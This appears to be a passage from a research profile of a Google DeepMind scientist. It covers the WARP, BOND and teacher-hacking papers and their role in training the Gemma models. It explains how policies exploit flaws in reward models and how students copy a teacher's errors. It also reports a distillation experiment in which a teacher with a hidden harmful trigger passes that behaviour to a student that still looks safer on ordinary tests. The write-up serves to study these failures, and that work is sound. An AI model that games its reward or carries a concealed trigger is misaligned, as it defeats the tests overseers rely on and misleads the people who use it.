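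Later papers on reward models that cite WARM include *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026). These citations do not show that WARM's results have been replicated, and the results above all come from its inventors' own tests on one summarisation task. A stronger test would build a shared bias into the labels and have people judge the outcome.

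### Averaging the language models as well

Five months after WARM, *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) applied weight averaging to the language model itself. Ferret is second of the ten authors. A strong KL penalty preserves what the model learned before RL but lowers the reward. WARP aims to get more reward at any given KL by merging models in three steps.

The first step replaces the fixed starting model, from which the penalty measures distance, with a moving average of the policy's own parameters. After every training step, this reference moves 1 per cent of the way towards the current policy. If the policy stood still, the reference would close half the gap in about 69 steps. The policy therefore can't change abruptly, but it can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. In the experiments, a fixed reference with the same penalty strength soon stopped progress,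 and removing the penalty led to reward hacking and a sharp rise in KL. The moving reference reached higher rewards than the fixed one without that rise.

The second step merges two or more policies trained separately from the same starting point. In the main experiments, the runs differed only in the order of the prompts. Training moves a model's parameters away from the starting point, and the directions of two runs were nearly at right angles. If each run moves the parameters a distance of 1, their average is only 0.71 from the start, so plain averaging undoes part of the training. WARP instead uses *spherical interpolation*, which follows an arc between the two endpoints and keeps the distance at 1. The merged policy earned a higher reward than either original, at a slightly higher KL.

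The third step moves the merged policy part of the way back towards the starting point:

θ = (1 − η)θ_start + ηθ_merged

Setting η to 1 leaves the merged policy unchanged, while setting it to 0 discards all the training. At values in between, the KL falls proportionally faster than the reward, so moving the merged policy partway back toward the initial model gives a better trade-off between reward and KL than stopping the RL run earlier. Ramé and colleagues usually set η to 0.3 and used the result as the starting point for another round of all three steps.

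They tested WARP on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models. Later versions of Gemma used both WARM and WARP. The table shows average scores from side-by-side comparisons with two models from the French company Mistral. A response scores 0.5 if it is slightly better than the other, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better, with negative scores for worse responses.

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
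|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B, version 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One RL run with a moving reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The gains were modest and stopped after the third round. The model from that round scored higher than Gemma 1.1 on all the standard tests used. It scored 66.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 1.1. The gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was smaller, from 56.4 to 57.6.

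Three rounds with two policies per round took 46,000 RL steps, about five times as many as the standard single run of 9,000. The table therefore doesn't separate the benefit of merging from that of more training. Ramé and colleagues call the extra computation "a feature rather than a bug" because it offers a way to improve a model after pretraining without increasing the computation needed to run it.

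WARP also depends on the reward model it is given. For WARM, the researchers had used a stronger reward model as an independent check, but they could not do so for WARP because they were already using the largest one available. They acknowledge that the reward model's scores are reliable only while the policy stays close to the starting model. If both policies exploit the same flaw in the reward, merging them is unlikely to correct this. The researchers present WARP as one part of a wider safety effort and say that developers who keep repeating the procedure would need to repeat their safety assessments too.

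## Distillation, the Gemma models and the current role, mid-2024 to 2026

A month after WARP, much of the same group at Google DeepMind proposed another way to raise a language model's reward without moving it too far from its starting point. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the best. It works well without further training, but best-of-16 requires generating 16 responses to get one. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to reach that quality in a single attempt.

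The name stands for Best-of-N Distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher, and here the teacher is the starting model with the selection step added. Ferret is fourth of the 20 authors, and the paper does not list individual contributions. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites it as a 2025 ICLR conference paper.

### Best-of-N in a single attempt

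Suppose a model gives a weak answer to a prompt 50 per cent of the time, a fair one 30 per cent of the time and a good one 20 per cent of the time. Best-of-2 returns the weak answer only if both draws are weak, which happens 25 per cent of the time. There is a 64 per cent chance that neither draw is good, so it returns the fair answer 39 per cent of the time (64 minus 25) and the good one the remaining 36 per cent.

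| Answer | One draw | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Fair | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| Good | 20% | 36% | 59% |

Sessa and colleagues derived the general formula:

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) × p(y)ᴺ⁻¹ × c(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that a random response from the starting model scores no higher than y. The factor c(y) corrects for drawing the same response more than once and lies between 1 and N. For the good answer under best-of-2, the formula gives 0.2 × 1 × 1.8, or 0.36.

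This is also the exact optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective when the reward is log p(y) plus a small correction and β is 1/(N − 1). Choosing N therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty, with β equal to 1 for best-of-2 and one third for best-of-4. The reward depends only on how a response ranks, so rescaling the reward model's scores changes nothing. The logarithm also penalises bad responses heavily. A response that beats only 1 per cent of the others gets −4.6, a middling one −0.7 and the best one 0, so the model gains most by avoiding its worst answers.

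Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two properties make BOND harder to exploit than ordinary RLHF. This is plausible because, if a flaw in the reward model gives one odd response a huge score, ordinary RL strongly reinforces that response, while best-of-N can raise its probability by a factor of N at most. But best-of-N still picks the odd response whenever it is among the N samples, so the protection weakens as N grows. If the response makes up one in a thousand of the model's responses, best-of-4 picks it about 0.4 per cent of the time and best-of-1,024 about 64 per cent of the time. The paper does not test the conjecture directly.

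BOND trains the model using two measures of its distance from the best-of-N distribution. Minimising the forward KL means imitating best-of-N samples, which covers the whole range of good responses but can spread the model's probability too widely. The backward KL leads to RL on the model's own responses, which concentrates on the most likely good ones and can destroy variety. On XSum, with the entailment reward from the 2023 summarisation paper and N set to 8, an equal mix of the two reduced both distances and raised the rank of the summaries about as much as the backward KL did alone. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell developed the same formulation at about the same time, but used only the backward KL.

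A large N also takes a lot of compute during training, so the practical version, J-BOND, never goes above 2. This works because the best of two best-of-2 responses is the same as the best of four, and ten such doublings give best-of-1,024. J-BOND imitates the best-of-2 of an *anchor*, a moving average of the model like WARP's reference, so the target improves as the model does. For each prompt, it needs two responses from the anchor and one from the model. The model learns to imitate the better anchor response, and gets a penalty of log 16, about 2.8, if its own response is worse than both. A median response is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is 0.7, which matches the ideal reward.

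In the main test, on Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL than REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm, did at any of four penalty strengths. With J-BOND, the developer also doesn't have to set a penalty in advance, but someone still has to decide when to stop training, because the KL keeps rising and each doubling of N brings the model closer to exploiting the reward. Both methods were trained on the same reward model that scored them, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer J-BOND's responses.

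### When the student learns the teacher's mistakes

BOND's teacher is only as good as the reward model that picks the responses. Ordinary distillation, in which a small model copies a larger one, has a similar weakness, because the larger model only approximates what its developers want. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* whether a student can do the equivalent of reward hacking. They define *teacher hacking* as a student getting closer to its teacher while getting further from the target the teacher was supposed to approximate. Daniil Tiapkin, the first author, did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind, and Ferret is third of the seven authors.

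Nobody can measure the second distance when the target is human writing, because nobody knows how likely a person is to write each possible summary. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore replaced the human with a third language model, the *oracle*, whose probabilities they could compute. The oracle, Flan-T5-XL with 3 billion parameters, wrote responses to real prompts, and a teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million both learned from them. The student then trained on the teacher's probabilities for every next token, with no further input from the oracle. The researchers measured the student's KL from both the teacher and the oracle on prompts the student had not trained on.

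In the main experiment, the student learned to summarise by making 50 passes through 200,000 XSum prompts, each paired with one fixed teacher response. Its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, which is the sign of teacher hacking. The effect was modest, since the paper's main plot shows distance from the oracle on a scale of only 18.8 to 19.8.

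This student kept getting closer to the teacher on new prompts, whereas a student that overfits does well on its training data but moves away from the teacher on new ones. The distinction between overfitting and teacher hacking is less clear in some other runs. With a student of 77 million parameters, the distance from the 800-million-parameter teacher rose slightly, and Tiapkin and colleagues classify that run as ordinary overfitting. With a smaller teacher, the student's distance from the teacher levelled off while its distance from the oracle rose. They count this as teacher hacking, although their formal definition requires the distance from the teacher to fall.

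Teacher hacking disappeared when the student trained on new responses in every pass, whether the teacher or the student generated them, and both distances kept falling. Mixing in student responses also helped. When the student generated 10 per cent of the training batches, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50 per cent the researchers saw no teacher hacking. Stopping after one to three passes through the fixed data also avoided it.

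Tiapkin and colleagues attributed the difference to diversity, and tested this by cutting the number of prompts while keeping the number of fixed responses at 200,000. One student got two responses to each of 100,000 prompts, and another got five responses to each of 40,000. Both stayed about as close to the teacher as before but ended up further from the oracle, so a developer who measured only agreement with the teacher would have missed the damage. The same happened with a set of general instructions, but cutting the prompts made almost no difference to translation from English to German. The researchers suggest that the short sentences in the translation data had little diversity to lose. When they kept all the prompts and added a second and third response to each, the student got closer to the oracle on all three tasks.

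Developers have no oracle in practice, so the paper also describes a warning sign they could use. When plotted against training time on logarithmic scales, the distance from the teacher fell along a straight line with fresh data, but with fixed data it departed from that line at around the time teacher hacking began. The evidence comes from small models of one family, and a curve can bend for other reasons.

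The synthetic oracle limits the result in other ways. Related models can imitate a model with 3 billion parameters much more easily than they can imitate a person, and the teacher's errors in this experiment are those of a smaller model trained on a sample of the oracle's text. A real teacher may also have systematic faults, such as a bias towards long answers learned from its own reward model. Fresh data can't remove these, because a student that imitates its teacher perfectly will have them too. No one read the summaries to check whether moving away from the oracle made them worse. The paper warns that teacher hacking could pass unsafe behaviour from teacher to student, but it doesn't test this.

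### Later evidence on fresh data

Later work complicates the advice to use fresh data. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the fresh-data method to train small models on mathematics problems, with the student writing its own solutions and a larger teacher assessing each token. They found a failure they call *student-induced teacher hacking*. The student fell into loops, in one case writing "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The share of responses with loops rose from 16.8 per cent before training to 48.4 per cent after it.

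The teacher failed to correct the loops because it scores each token given the preceding text, and after a phrase has appeared sixteen times, the most likely continuation is the same phrase again. Sixteen repetitions cut the measured KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63, so the two models agreed almost perfectly even though the output was useless. When Yu and colleagues gave the teacher the student's looping text to continue, it continued the loop in 93 per cent of cases.

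This contradicts a general rule that fresh data prevents teacher hacking, but not the 2025 experiments. Length may account for much of the difference. Tiapkin and colleagues capped their summaries at 128 tokens, while the looping students wrote 22,395 tokens on average, which left far more room to get stuck. Yu and colleagues' remedy also kept the fresh data, but trained only on the tokens where student and teacher disagreed most. This raised average accuracy from 6.9 to 20.3 per cent with the most mismatched pair of models and made responses much shorter. So the problem seems to be treating agreement as a sign of quality, as it was in the experiments with fewer prompts.

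A more artificial case gives some support to the warning about unsafe behaviour. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues with a teacher sabotaged to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. A clean student learned the same behaviour from prompts with the trigger, but it also got better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so ordinary safety tests could have recorded an improvement. The attack needed both a corrupted teacher and corrupted prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often distillation passes on harmful behaviour by accident.

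### From the papers to Gemma

Google used BOND before publishing it. According to Sessa and colleagues, Gemma 1.1, CodeGemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma, a variant with a different architecture whose report Ferret also co-wrote, were fine-tuned with J-BOND. As evidence of the method's quality, they mention that the 7B version of Gemma 1.1 beat Mistral 7B on safety and instruction following. This compares two finished products from different companies, so it can't isolate BOND's contribution.

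According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), post-training combined distillation from a large teacher with RL "based on improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP, the three methods from 2024. The report doesn't detail the improvements. Some of the reward came from averaged reward models trained on human feedback, and some from running the model's code or comparing its answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones. Such checks leave less room for reward hacking than a learned score, but they work only where a program can verify the answer.

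Gemma 3 was much stronger than Gemma 2. The 27B model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 55.6 to 89.0, and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous responses side by side, rose from 1220 to 1338. Google DeepMind credits the new post-training recipe as a whole with gains in mathematics, conversation and other skills. The report's ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, cover areas such as the architecture and image handling. They do not isolate the effects of BOND, WARM and WARP from one another or from those of the new teacher, data and rewards.

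The link to the 2024 papers is weaker for Gemma 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, with an added *thinking mode* in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report doesn't mention any of the three methods, so Gemma 4 may or may not use some form of them. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 89.2 on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, against 20.8 for Gemma 3, which had no thinking mode. Again, nothing links the gain to a particular method from Ferret's papers.

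Ferret is one of more than 70 core contributors to Gemma 4, along with Ramé, Vieillard, Hussenot, Sessa and other co-authors of the 2024 papers. The Gemma 4 report lists their names but not their tasks. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (August 2026) thanks Ferret in its acknowledgements but does not list Ferret as a contributor. DiffusionGemma is an experimental version of Gemma 4 that refines blocks of 256 tokens at once instead of writing one token at a time. Alexis Jacq, Ferret's co-author on the lazy-MDP paper, worked on its fine-tuning framework.

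### Current role

In September 2025, Ferret's personal page described a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on RL and language models and has contributed to "large-scale efforts including Bard, Gemini and Gemma". Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in early 2024. The page lists the reports on Gemini, the first Gemma models and RecurrentGemma among Ferret's publications, but it doesn't specify which tasks Ferret did or which versions of the models they were for.

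The text was probably already out of date by then. It still describes BOND as a preprint and leaves out the teacher hacking paper, so the list of publications seems to stop in mid-2024. The Gemma 4 report is better evidence of recent work. It places Ferret on a Google DeepMind project that published its results in July 2026, and there is no sign of a later move.

*Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, one of the last entries on the page, connects Ferret's work on language models to the credit assignment problem of his thesis. The 2024 workshop paper, written with Eduardo Pignatelli and others, is about using language models to judge an RL agent's actions.

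The page contains no opinions on AI risk or on aligning AI systems with human intentions. The BOND paper ends with the hope that the method will help make AI systems safer, and the teacher hacking paper presents its findings as a step towards more reliable models. The papers have 20 and seven authors respectively, and neither attributes these statements to Ferret individually.
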